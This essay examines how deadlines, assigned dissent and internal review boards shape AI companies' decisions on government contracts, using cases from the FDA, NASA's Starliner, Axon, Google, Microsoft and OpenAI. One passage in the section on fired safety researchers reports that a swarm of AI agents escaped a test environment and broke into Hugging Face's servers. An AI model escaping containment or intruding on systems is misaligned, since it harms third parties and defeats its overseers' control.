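The trouble seems to come from work being rushed at the end of a review rather than from a lack of thinking time overall, since a drug approved in month ten has been in review twice as long as one approved in month five. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they rushed to finalise drug labels, which carry the warnings and the instructions for safe use, and that deadlines made it harder to consult outside advisers. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were indeed less likely to go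 before an advisory committee. It is less clear whether drugs approved right at the deadline were even less likely to do so, because the difference was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

Like a drug label, the wording of what a customer may and may not do is worked out at the end of the process. OpenAI, for example, rewrote its surveillance terms within three days of signing. A company might therefore spend months on a deal and still rush the part that matters most.

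Two comparisons suggest that the near-deadline drugs were not simply harder cases, which take longer to review and so would tend to end up near the deadline. The comparison group included drugs that had missed the deadline, which were presumably harder still. The researchers also got similar results when they compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992. This evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random, and later analyses by the FDA economist Nardinelli and others have challenged how robust the original finding is. The sample also contains only approved drugs, so it can't show whether deadlines led to hasty rejections.

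The best newer evidence extends beyond the United States and covers deadlines that no law imposes. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that drug regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.64 percent of their approvals in December, more than double the share of an average month. Approvals also jumped before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before the Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West. No regulator had a formal year-end target. Staff apparently just wanted to finish pending work before a holiday.

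Drugs approved in December later had about 20 percent more reports of side effects in both America and Europe, though the American estimate passes only the loosest of the usual statistical tests. Popular drugs attract more reports whatever their quality, a serious problem with this sort of data, but controlling for the size of the US market didn't remove the effect. Companies also didn't seem to be timing their applications to take advantage of December, since American drugs due for a decision that month, based on their application dates, had no more reports than others.

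Cohen and colleagues suggest that a hurried regulator would approve a drug rather than reject it because an approval is immediately visible and easy to count, while the harm from a bad one takes years to appear and nobody ever sees the harm that a rejection prevented. Sales targets and the Pentagon's monthly reports on "deployment velocity" count the same sort of visible output. An AI company that measures its government team by signed contracts will give it the incentives of a regulator in December, even without an official deadline.

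Expiring budgets have a similar effect. US agencies must commit most of their discretionary budgets by 30 September or hand the money back. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that agencies spend 4.9 times as much on purchases in the last week of the budget year as in an average week. Liebman and Mahoney's 2013 working paper examines quality across 686 large information technology projects worth $130 billion. Agencies rated these projects using their chief information officers' assessments and data on cost and timeliness. Projects that began in the last week of the budget year had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower rating.

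The Department of Justice had special permission to carry unused technology money into the next year. It had a much smaller rush of technology spending in September and no drop in quality. This result is encouraging because it suggests that removing the deadline prevents the damage, but Liebman and Mahoney warn that it comes from one department and a small number of contracts.

In their explanation, agencies hold money back in case something urgent comes up, and when nothing does, they spend the remainder on things they would have turned down in March. Tired officials misjudging good projects have little to do with it, though overworked contracting staff may add to the problem. An AI company that receives an urgent request in September can ask whether the agency has an urgent need or just money that expires at the end of the month. If the need is weak, officials are more likely not to have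 thought the deal through, including who will use the model and for what.

Deadlines may still do more good than harm. FDA reviews took an average of 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, and sick people benefited from getting good drugs sooner. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the net effect may have been positive. Hegseth made a similar argument when he ordered the Pentagon to speed up, and a company that dismisses it ignores the harm to soldiers and analysts who wait a year for a useful tool.

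Still, a general argument for moving faster doesn't justify checking less carefully in the last week before a deadline. Cohen and colleagues argue that if drug regulators are too cautious, they should relax the standard for every drug, and that there is no good reason to relax it only for drugs that come up in December. Likewise, a company that thinks its reviews are too strict can loosen them for all its contracts, but it shouldn't loosen them only when a customer's deadline is close.

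### When the other side sets the date

Unlike the FDA's deadlines, Hegseth's three-day ultimatum to Anthropic was a move in a negotiation, so research on bargaining is more relevant to it than research on overwork.

Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) had pairs of people bargain over money with a fixed time limit and found that a large share of the agreements came in the final moments. This suggests that waiting until the end is normal, and that the last offer before a deadline may not be the last one available. Moore (2004) found that negotiators tend to think a deadline weakens only them, forgetting that the other side also goes without a deal if the talks fail.

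Time pressure can also make people worse at finding terms that suit both sides. In experiments by De Dreu (2003), hurried negotiators relied more on stereotypes about their opponents, were slower to give up the assumption that any gain for the other side was a loss for their own, and reached agreements with less total value. A hurried company might therefore treat a request for fewer refusals and a request for mass surveillance as a single hostile demand, even though it could grant much of the first and refuse the second.

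These findings apply only weakly to the Pentagon's ultimatum. In the experiments, both sides lose only the deal when time runs out. The Pentagon would also lose a model it relied on, but its ultimatum included a penalty for Anthropic alone, and no experiment of this kind lets one player bar the other from a market.

A company facing a deadline would want to know whether the government will enforce it, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. The administration acted on its threat to Anthropic on the day of the deadline. But the Pentagon accepted new surveillance language from OpenAI three days later, and it missed its own deadline for removing Claude.

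This kind of deadline influences a decision by changing the consequences of refusal, and more time to think wouldn't have altered those consequences. Extra time would still help a company that hasn't decided what it wants, because people in that position are likely to give the other side's deadline more weight than anything else in the negotiation.

### Fast decisions that turned out well

Any general argument against fast decisions has to account for the people who decide both quickly and well. In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt (1989) studied the top executives of eight microcomputer companies. The fast teams used more information and considered more options than the slow teams, although she had expected them to cut corners. The companies that decided fast also performed better.

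The fast teams managed this through habits that were in place before any particular decision came up. They constantly tracked current figures on the business. They compared several options at once, whereas slow teams looked for a new option only after dropping the last one. They also relied on an experienced adviser, and when they couldn't agree, the chief executive and the relevant department head decided after hearing everyone.

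Eisenhardt's findings are encouraging for a company that wants to prepare, but less so for one facing an ultimatum. Her fast decisions still took weeks or months, up to about four months, and her teams set their own pace. The findings of the two studies can both be true, because in the patent study somebody took hours away from people who were already busy, while in Eisenhardt's companies well-run teams achieved speed themselves. Her study is also a small basis for a general rule, since it covered eight companies in one industry and relied largely on interviews, and the fast teams may simply have been better at everything.

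Gary Klein studied decisions made in much less time. He and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents and found that they seldom compared options. A commander would recognise the type of fire, think of an action that usually works, mentally run through it to check for problems, and give the order. This took seconds, and it generally worked because the commander had seen a great many fires and could notice when one was behaving oddly.

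Klein later wrote a paper with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for studying how intuition goes wrong. They had expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they concluded that quick judgement deserves trust when the situation has stable patterns and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice and prompt, clear feedback. Nurses, firefighters and chess players often meet these conditions, but long-range political forecasters don't, however senior they are. How confident a person feels is not a reliable guide to whether their judgement deserves trust.

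The patent data fit this quite well. An examiner's grant rate jumped after each promotion, then drifted down over the years before the next one. After nine years in the most senior grade, examiners' grant rate was more than 5 percentage points lower than when they entered it. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners slowly learned to find good grounds for rejection in the shorter time. But they learned over years, on one narrow task, with an average of roughly 130 applications each in the sample.

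### Does a first classified contract meet those conditions?

An AI company making its first high-stakes government deployment has no practice at such decisions, and even after five classified contracts it would have far less than a patent examiner gets in a year. It can hire people with experience, such as procurement lawyers or retired officers, but their experience will mostly be with products that do one job, not with general-purpose models.

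AI companies also get worse feedback on their decisions than fire commanders, who see within minutes whether the fire is going out. A company whose model runs on a classified network may never learn that an analyst trusted a wrong answer. It does get public reaction promptly, as OpenAI did. Executives can learn a lot from that reaction about announcing a deal, but very little about whether the model is safe to use for the work. After a few announcements without an uproar, they will feel practised and may mistake skill at announcing deals for skill at judging safety.

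The cases are also unfamiliar, because each new model has new abilities and new ways of failing. Lessons from last year's deployment may not hold for this year's.

Parts of the decision do meet the conditions. An experienced government-contracts lawyer has read hundreds of termination and liability clauses and seen which ones held up in disputes, so they can probably judge a new one in an hour. A security engineer can quickly say whether a proposed network allows updates. Checking a draft against a written red line, as Anthropic did, is also a familiar task. A company can reasonably trust fast answers to questions like these.

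The company should not extend that trust to judgments about whether the model is reliable enough for an untested use, or whether the benefits of an open-ended agreement exceed its harms. A senior executive may well have a strong feeling about either by the second day. Kahneman and Klein's work suggests giving that feeling little weight, because nothing in the executive's experience could have trained it.

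## Does assigning people to argue against a deal improve the decision?

A decision red team is a group assigned to argue against a proposed deal, as a check on executives who feel sure about it without good grounds. (The better-known kind of red team attacks a model to find its flaws.) A hurried group mostly ends up where its members started, so a company with three days to answer has a lot to gain from including someone who already opposes the deal. It is less clear that assigning someone to oppose it helps.

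### Company takeovers have the same problem

Investment bankers who advise a company's board on buying another company usually earn most of their fee only if the purchase goes through. The financier Felix Rohatyn told the columnist Andrew Ross Sorkin that "the majority of fees are conditional" (column reposted by natgagu, 2010).

In his letter to Berkshire Hathaway shareholders for 2009, Warren Buffett proposed that when a company plans to pay for a takeover with its own shares, the directors should hire a second adviser to argue against it, and pay that adviser only if the deal fails. His reason, quoted in PCBB (2010), was that in more than fifty years on company boards he had often heard bankers explain why the target was worth more than its market price, but had never heard them or the managers discuss the true value of what the buyer was giving up. He told boards unwilling to go that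 far, "Don't ask the barber whether you need a haircut," advice The D&O Diary also quotes.

AI companies are prone to the same omission. The sales team can say what a government contract is worth, but the things the company gives up, such as influence over how officials use the model, have no price, and often nobody is responsible for raising them.

Some evidence suggests Buffett was right about the problem. Rau (2000) found that investment banks' share of the takeover market rose with the proportion of deals they completed and was unrelated to how well their earlier clients performed afterwards. In tender offers, where the buyer appeals directly to the target's shareholders, buyers did worse when more of the bank's fee depended on closing the deal.

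The evidence on his remedy is very thin. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of takeovers with and without an adviser paid to oppose them, and most of the writing on red teams in acquisitions is advice. Porchlight Books' *Let's Get Persian*, for example, lists sensible ways to build disagreement into business decisions, including bets, escalation systems and a second meeting to reconsider the conclusion of the first, but listing them doesn't show that they work. Buyers often hire a second bank as a check on the first, though this can't help much if both banks need the deal to close.

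Buffett's adviser would also be as biased as the bankers, but against the deal. That can work if the directors hear both sides impartially. It works less well at an AI company where the chief executive personally negotiated the contract and also decides whether to accept it.

### Devil's advocates beat no challenge at all

The experiments on assigned opposition are better, although nearly all of them use invented business cases. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had small groups of MBA students recommend a strategy for a company. In the consensus groups, everyone talked until they agreed. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members wrote a plan and listed its assumptions, the other half criticised it, and the first half revised it until both halves could accept it. In the dialectical inquiry groups, the second half instead wrote a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, and then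 the two halves debated.

Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions from both conflict methods above those from consensus. Dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at drawing out good assumptions. But the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to work together again.

*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) offers one explanation for the difference in quality. Groups that used either conflict method produced better work than the average of their own members, but consensus groups did not. So consensus groups seem to leave some of their members' knowledge unused.

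Other experiments had given conflicting results, so Schwenk (1990) pooled them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Devil's advocacy did better than an unchallenged expert recommendation. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was weaker. By contrast, *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reported two experiments in which business students and experienced managers ran simulated companies, and the results favoured dialectical inquiry over both alternatives.

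It is therefore still unclear which method is better, but there is decent evidence that either one beats an unchallenged recommendation, which is probably what most chief executives receive from their deal teams.

The lower satisfaction matters because the people who lose the argument may later have to monitor the deployment. A red team can easily cause both disagreement about the task and personal friction. *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996) studied actual top management teams and found that disagreement about the task was associated with better decisions, and personal friction with worse ones.

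### Sincere opponents do better

Everyone knows that a devil's advocate may not believe what they are arguing. Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that groups came up with more and better ideas when they faced someone who sincerely held a minority view than when they faced a devil's advocate. This held even when the group knew that the devil's advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, so the role-playing itself seems to weaken the effect. In related work, Nemeth's team found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more reasons for the view they already had. An executive might therefore become more confident about a deal without understanding it any better.

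Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) tested a more practical outcome, with 201 employees and managers instead of students. Groups of three had to decide a business case and could choose what further information to read. Groups tend to pick material that supports the option they already favour. Some groups included a member who really preferred another option, and some used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement reduced one-sided reading more than devil's advocacy did, partly because it made the groups less confident.

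Neither study shows that sincere dissent leads to better contracts. Nemeth's team counted and rated ideas, and Schulz-Hardt's team looked at what people read. Still, both suggest that sincere dissent works better than assigned dissent, and what people choose to read matters a great deal when they have only three days. A company would do better to find people who already object to a deal than to appoint someone who doesn't to argue against it.

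### Imagining that the deal has failed

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. One advantage over devil's advocacy is that everyone does this, so nobody has to be the opponent.

The premortem's reputation rests largely on Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). People in that study gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they had to explain an outcome as certain. The certainty mattered more than whether they pictured the event in the past or the future. Gary Klein, who developed the premortem, wrote in 2007 that imagining an event had already happened made people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, but the experiment did not test whether the reasons were correct. The findings make "this deal went badly, explain why" a much better prompt than "what might go wrong?"

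Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it or listed its pros and cons. That is useful if people are overconfident, but the study didn't measure whether their lower confidence was more accurate. A premortem would presumably also make people doubt a good plan.

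A company that does a premortem on accepting a deal should also do one on refusing it, because otherwise the method is biased towards saying no. In the second premortem, the company would imagine that it turned the government down and regretted it a year later, perhaps because analysts used a worse model or because the government punished the company.

### NASA gave dissenters money and a procedure

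After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, the accident board recommended an independent technical authority. The authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, have sole power to waive them, and verify that each launch was ready. The board wanted NASA headquarters to fund the authority directly and give it no responsibility for schedule or cost, according to Spaceflight Now.

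NASA first planned a separate system of technical "warrant" holders. It later moved the authority into its ordinary engineering and safety departments, as Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner explain in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (2023), a seminar for NASA engineers. Technical authorities are still appointed and funded separately from the projects they oversee. Under NASA's rules (2023), a manager needs their formal agreement to accept a safety risk. Where human safety is involved, the people who will bear the risk must agree too. An AI company can't copy this rule, because the people a government investigates or targets have no say in the contract.

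NASA employees who disagree with a decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides first work out which facts they agree on, then present their positions together to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still not satisfied can appeal as far as the Administrator, who heads the agency. Managers must give the dissenter a documented answer and keep it in the project's records, according to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*. The rules also forbid retribution.

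In the seminar, Hyde and colleagues describe "churn", in which a disagreement festers and distracts a project. They say this happens most often after managers have accepted a risk and people still strongly disagree, but nobody has used the right to file a formal dissent and force a resolution.

### What happened on Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two NASA astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024, on a flight planned to last 8 to 14 days. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the crew docked only after recovering four of them. NASA and Boeing then argued for about two months over whether the astronauts should come home in the capsule. NASA brought it back empty that September, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft the following March.

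NASA released its investigation of the Starliner failure on 19 February 2026. The organisational findings drew on 66 interviews, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. The technical authorities and other NASA groups felt that programme leaders undervalued or ignored them. Many people believed those leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone, and some stopped objecting. One interviewee recalled people saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." Roberto, a management scholar who had studied the Columbia accident, quotes this passage in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026) and sees the same pattern in both cases.

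Schedule pressure had been building for years before the flight. Over a five-year period, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. The investigators said that always being close to a launch caused stress and fatigue, reduced trust and limited work to reduce risk (SpaceQ, 2026). Urgent requests with every new model could wear out an AI company's reviewers in the same way, even if the company can manage any single deadline.

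NASA also wanted Starliner to succeed so that it would have two companies able to carry its crews. When it announced the report, the agency admitted that this aim had influenced engineering and operational decisions. Roulette reported for Reuters that officials worried Boeing might abandon the programme, and that the investigators linked this worry to a reluctance to challenge the company. Staff at an AI company may feel a similar reluctance to challenge the Pentagon.

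Dissent had some effect. The technical authorities' complaints led to what the investigators called a "governance intervention", which secured more data analysis before the decision on the crew's return. NASA then chose the safer way home. This was a good choice, because another thruster failed during the empty capsule's descent, and losing the one remaining backup would have killed any crew aboard. NASA's outside safety panel had looked at the same decision a year earlier and, in its annual report (NASA, 2025), praised a process "rooted in a strong safety culture". The panel seems to have focused on the decision itself, while the investigators asked the people involved what it had taken to reach it. Both views are reasonable, but an organisation can't count on a few stubborn people holding out for two months, and an AI company facing an ultimatum wouldn't have that long.

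Some of the causes were mundane. The mission team's meetings had no published agendas, so people went to all of them in case the crew's return was decided at one. Interviewees said there was no clear way to resolve conflicts between the teams, even though NASA had many rules. The safety panel later argued that NASA should have formally classed the flight as a mishap or a close call once the capsule had docked, because that would have clarified who had the authority to decide.

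The burden of proof also caused trouble. NASA expects a formal dissent to rest on data and a clear rationale, which is reasonable when there is time to collect data. On Starliner, technical teams said they didn't have enough time to evaluate the data, and some people felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Under a deadline, requiring evidence for objections favours whoever wants to go ahead, as it favoured applicants at the patent office.

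### What protects a sincere dissenter?

People who sincerely object to a deal have more to lose than people assigned to argue against it. They have told their employer that it is about to make a mistake and may have to keep saying so, while a devil's advocate can go back to agreeing with everyone the next day.

In October 2026 OpenAI was at the centre of a dispute about this. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They published an open letter on 8 October and OpenAI replied the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

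OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It gave no further details.

The researchers deny mishandling anything. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. The letter says Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni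 believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the policies and the messages. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real safety concern. A company that handles classified contracts has to be able to dismiss people who leak. The case also had no known connection to a government deal.

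The researchers also wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until then. That complaint doesn't depend on who is right. If staff can't tell which conversation led to the three dismissals, they are likely to avoid any that seem similar. A company could reduce this risk by stating in writing, before a review starts, what the review's members may share and with whom. It could also require someone outside the deal's chain of command to approve any discipline of a person who has recently objected.

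A California law passed in 2025 bars large AI developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks. This may not be the protection a contract reviewer needs, because the law would often not cover a researcher who thinks a lawful contract is unwise.

### A brief for a decision red team

Four or five people are enough for a day's work on one contract. They should include a safety researcher who knows how the model fails at the proposed kind of task, a contracts lawyer who hasn't worked on the deal, and someone who has done the customer's job, such as a former intelligence analyst. None of them should report to the executive who negotiated the contract. Some will need security clearances, which the company has to arrange long before a request arrives.

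To find sincere opponents, the company can ask a dozen or so eligible staff to write down privately whether they would sign the deal, before any executive gives a view. The team should include at least two people who said they wouldn't. The company should ask them for their real opinion and leave them free to change it, because the experiments suggest that people are less persuasive when they argue an assigned position than when they believe what they argue. If nobody objects, the company should record that and ask an outside reader for a view, rather than assign someone to pretend to object.

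Members should get the same pay whether the company signs or not. Buffett's fee makes sense for an outside adviser on a single takeover, but employees who earned a bonus for every deal the company rejected would oppose them all, and executives would soon stop listening. The company can instead reward members for specific objections that change a clause or later prove correct. It should also credit members who examine a deal closely and report that it is sound.

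The day can start with half an hour in which each member works alone on the two premortems, one for signing and one for refusing. Working alone keeps the first speaker from setting everyone's direction. The team then reads the contract's key clauses and questions the deal team. By evening it delivers a memo of about two pages containing:

1. The best case against signing, in terms its members actually believe.
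2. The assumptions on which the deal depends, with the name of whoever checked each one, or "nobody".
3. The changes to the contract that would alter the team's view.
4. What it could not check in a day, and how long each check would take.
5. Each member's own recommendation, with no attempt to produce a consensus.

The team should be able to object solely because nobody has tested the model on this task. It shouldn't have to prove that the model will fail, since a day is too short for that. The decision-maker then answers each point in writing before signing, as NASA managers must answer a formal dissent. The company's rules for its review bodies determine whether a negative memo can stop a deal.

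A red team becomes a ritual when people learn that its work won't affect the decision. The company may convene it after the chief executive has promised the customer to sign, or give the job to the same well-known sceptic every time, so that colleagues can predict the arguments and ignore them. The memo may become a form listing the same five risks each month. This is worse than having no red team if executives feel they have heard the other side.

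The company can check for this by recording what each memo changed. If ten memos in a row haven't altered a clause, delayed a signature or prompted a test, the team is probably seeing the deals too late or has worked out what the executives want to hear, though it's possible that all ten deals were excellent.

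## What have internal review bodies stopped, and how were they bypassed?

A red team's memo is useful only if the team sees the contract before anyone signs it. Several technology companies have had standing review bodies for years, and some of these bodies have stopped projects. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, banned facial recognition on its cameras because of its ethics board's work. Google left a Pentagon drone contest after an ethics review. Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli military unit after an investigation.

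The public record is too incomplete to calculate how often internal review bodies succeed, because failures come out through lawsuits, resignations and leaks, while proposals that reviewers quietly stop seldom make the news. The known failures do show how companies get past their reviewers. In the best-documented cases, the reviewers never saw the project, they saw a milder version of it, or somebody wrongly said that it had approval or didn't need any. Executives didn't openly overrule a negative finding in these cases.

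### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on users of its search engine Bing in India without their knowledge. It did so without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

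The board could review only what the two companies sent it. Formally, a release needed the board's clearance, but Microsoft already had the model and owned the search engine, so it could start the test without any action by the board.

Not much happened afterwards. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about Microsoft's test in India informally, after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. It is unclear how much Altman knew, because Microsoft reportedly didn't tell OpenAI's leadership at the time. Microsoft first told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, and later confirmed that they had.

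The test itself was probably not very dangerous. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company that the model was not a huge risk. She objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

Campbell argues that bypassing review can become a habit, because staff who have seen one model skip it without consequences have less reason to submit the next. Still, a board that people sometimes bypass can be better than none. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

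OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the safety panel had approved. In December 2022, according to the New Yorker investigation, Altman assured them that the panel had approved several features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documentation and learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial features, one that let users fine-tune the model and another that deployed it as a personal assistant.

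Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go before the Deployment Safety Board. When she checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, she found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". She sent the model to the board anyway, to be safe (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*).

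Murati had other complaints about Altman, and the lawsuit came from Musk, who runs a competing AI company. She also described a "misalignment" between Altman's account and the lawyer's, so there may have been a misunderstanding. But the review was equally at risk whether Altman misled her or misheard the lawyer. It went ahead because Murati, a senior executive, doubted what Altman told her and knew whom to ask. A junior product manager might have taken Altman's word.

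### Axon's ethics board

Axon's AI Ethics Board had 12 members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. It was only advisory, and Axon had rejected some of its advice, but the board influenced the company for several years. Axon withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media and promoted legislation on licence-plate readers, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Members could also see what Axon was considering building long before the public could.

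Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering a proposal for drones armed with Tasers. In spring 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. Because the board knew Axon might go ahead anyway, it also set out the controls a responsible pilot would need.

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that it was developing Taser drones to install in schools and other public places, alongside live-streaming surveillance cameras. Axon's ethics board had never considered this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, said he "begged Rick not to go public" without the consultation that the board's operating principles required, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*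 (2023).

Smith told the Associated Press that the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public conversation about school safety (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). He had a point, since announcing a drone is very different from flying one in a school. But the idea predated the Uvalde shooting. In his 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, Smith had imagined a Taser drone stopping a shooting at a daycare centre. He had three years to bring that idea to the board, which discussed Taser drones for more than a year of that time.

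Within days of the announcement, nine of the 12 members resigned and Axon halted the programme. The halt was temporary, and by April 2023 the company was again writing about "less-lethal robotic payloads". That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. It had not shipped a Taser drone to any customer, according to its annual report for 2022–23.

By resigning, the members also lost their early view of Axon's plans, which they had valued and used to inform the public. Axon replaced them with a council that advises on "a limited number of products per year". An Axon executive vice-president leads the council, although the company calls it independent, and The Markup found no public reports from it on Axon's website. Ryan Calo, a law professor who also resigned, concluded that ethics needs law as a backstop because commercial pressure can too easily override a board's advice.

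### Google's review stopped a bid, but not openly

Outsiders know much less about Google's reviewers. Bloomberg reported that the company left the drone swarm contest a few weeks after submitting its proposal, which had already succeeded. So either the ethics review started after Google had bid, or the company bid without waiting for the result.

Withdrawing at that point was fairly easy. Google had no contract to break, and the Pentagon had other contestants, including xAI, Palantir and OpenAI, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. Google hasn't disclosed whether the reviewers could block the project themselves or whether executives chose to follow their advice.

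Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", and it also told Bloomberg that it wanted to concentrate on "initiatives where our models are most effective". These reasons may be true as well, because a company with ethical doubts about a project may also have better uses for its engineers. Google was more direct in 2018, when it dropped out of bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract and said the contract didn't align with its AI principles, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*.

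By 2026 Google had removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, so its reviewers could no longer cite them as a public rule. Google may also have kept its reason vague to avoid offending a customer with which it was discussing a much larger deal. The vagueness makes the decision less useful as a precedent. Engineers planning the next drone project can't tell what was wrong with this one, and Pentagon officials can't tell whether different terms would have kept Google in the contest.

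### Microsoft found the evidence on its second attempt

Microsoft has a review process for what it calls sensitive uses of AI, meaning those that could affect a person's legal status or opportunities, injure someone, or threaten human rights. Its Responsible AI Transparency Report for 2024 counted more than 900 submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023. So employees do use the process, but the number of submissions doesn't show how many projects the reviewers stopped or how many were never submitted.

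The company's work for the Israeli military tested its reviews much harder. In May 2025, after protests from employees, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of an internal review and fact-finding by an outside firm. After interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, the investigators found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Microsoft's cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or on government clouds that other companies supplied.

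On 6 August the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* identifies the unit as Unit 8200, an elite branch of military intelligence, and reports that the arrangement had run in secret for years. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use* reports that it involved millions of calls a day.

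Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, which supported parts of the story. The investigators never opened the customer's files. Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators used Microsoft's own business records, including information on the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and AI services.

If the arrangement had been running for years, some of those records probably existed during the first review. The first investigators may not have known where to look, or may have relied on people who didn't tell them. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Guardian reported that senior executives worried some employees in Israel had concealed information when questioned. Microsoft has not publicly confirmed this. Smith, the company's president, thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information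 that Microsoft couldn't see because of its privacy commitments.

Those commitments are reasonable, since few customers would store files with a supplier that felt free to read them. But they make a ban on mass surveillance hard to enforce. Microsoft, for example, needed a journalist to tell it which customer, service and country to examine.

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. This is the only intervention here that took a working service away from a military customer. Microsoft could do it because the services ran in its own data centres. In an air-gapped deployment it would have had neither the usage records nor the means to switch anything off. The effect on surveillance may still have been small, because the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External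 Investigation and Follow Up*.

Microsoft also says in that summary, its final account of the affair, that it is revising its review of national security contracts before signing them. It plans to revisit its policies when the scope of a project or events in a country change, which might catch a contract that starts as ordinary storage and later expands to other uses. Employees can now report concerns anonymously through a channel called Trusted Technology Review.

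Microsoft is also re-examining how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. It doesn't explain why, but one likely problem is that an employee whose clearance forbids discussing a customer's project can't answer a reviewer's questions about it. Microsoft doesn't say whether the Unit 8200 work ever went through the old pre-contract review. If it did, the reviewers need better questions or better information; otherwise, the company needs to find out who decided it was exempt.

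### Safety committees review the model, not the customer

The companies that build the most advanced models also have safety committees, but these advise on a different question, whether to release a model. OpenAI announced its Safety Advisory Group in 2023. According to The Edge Singapore, the original design had a technical team send the group a monthly report, and the group then sent recommendations to chief executive Sam Altman and the board of directors. Under that design, Altman and his leadership team decided whether to release a model, and the board could reverse their decision.

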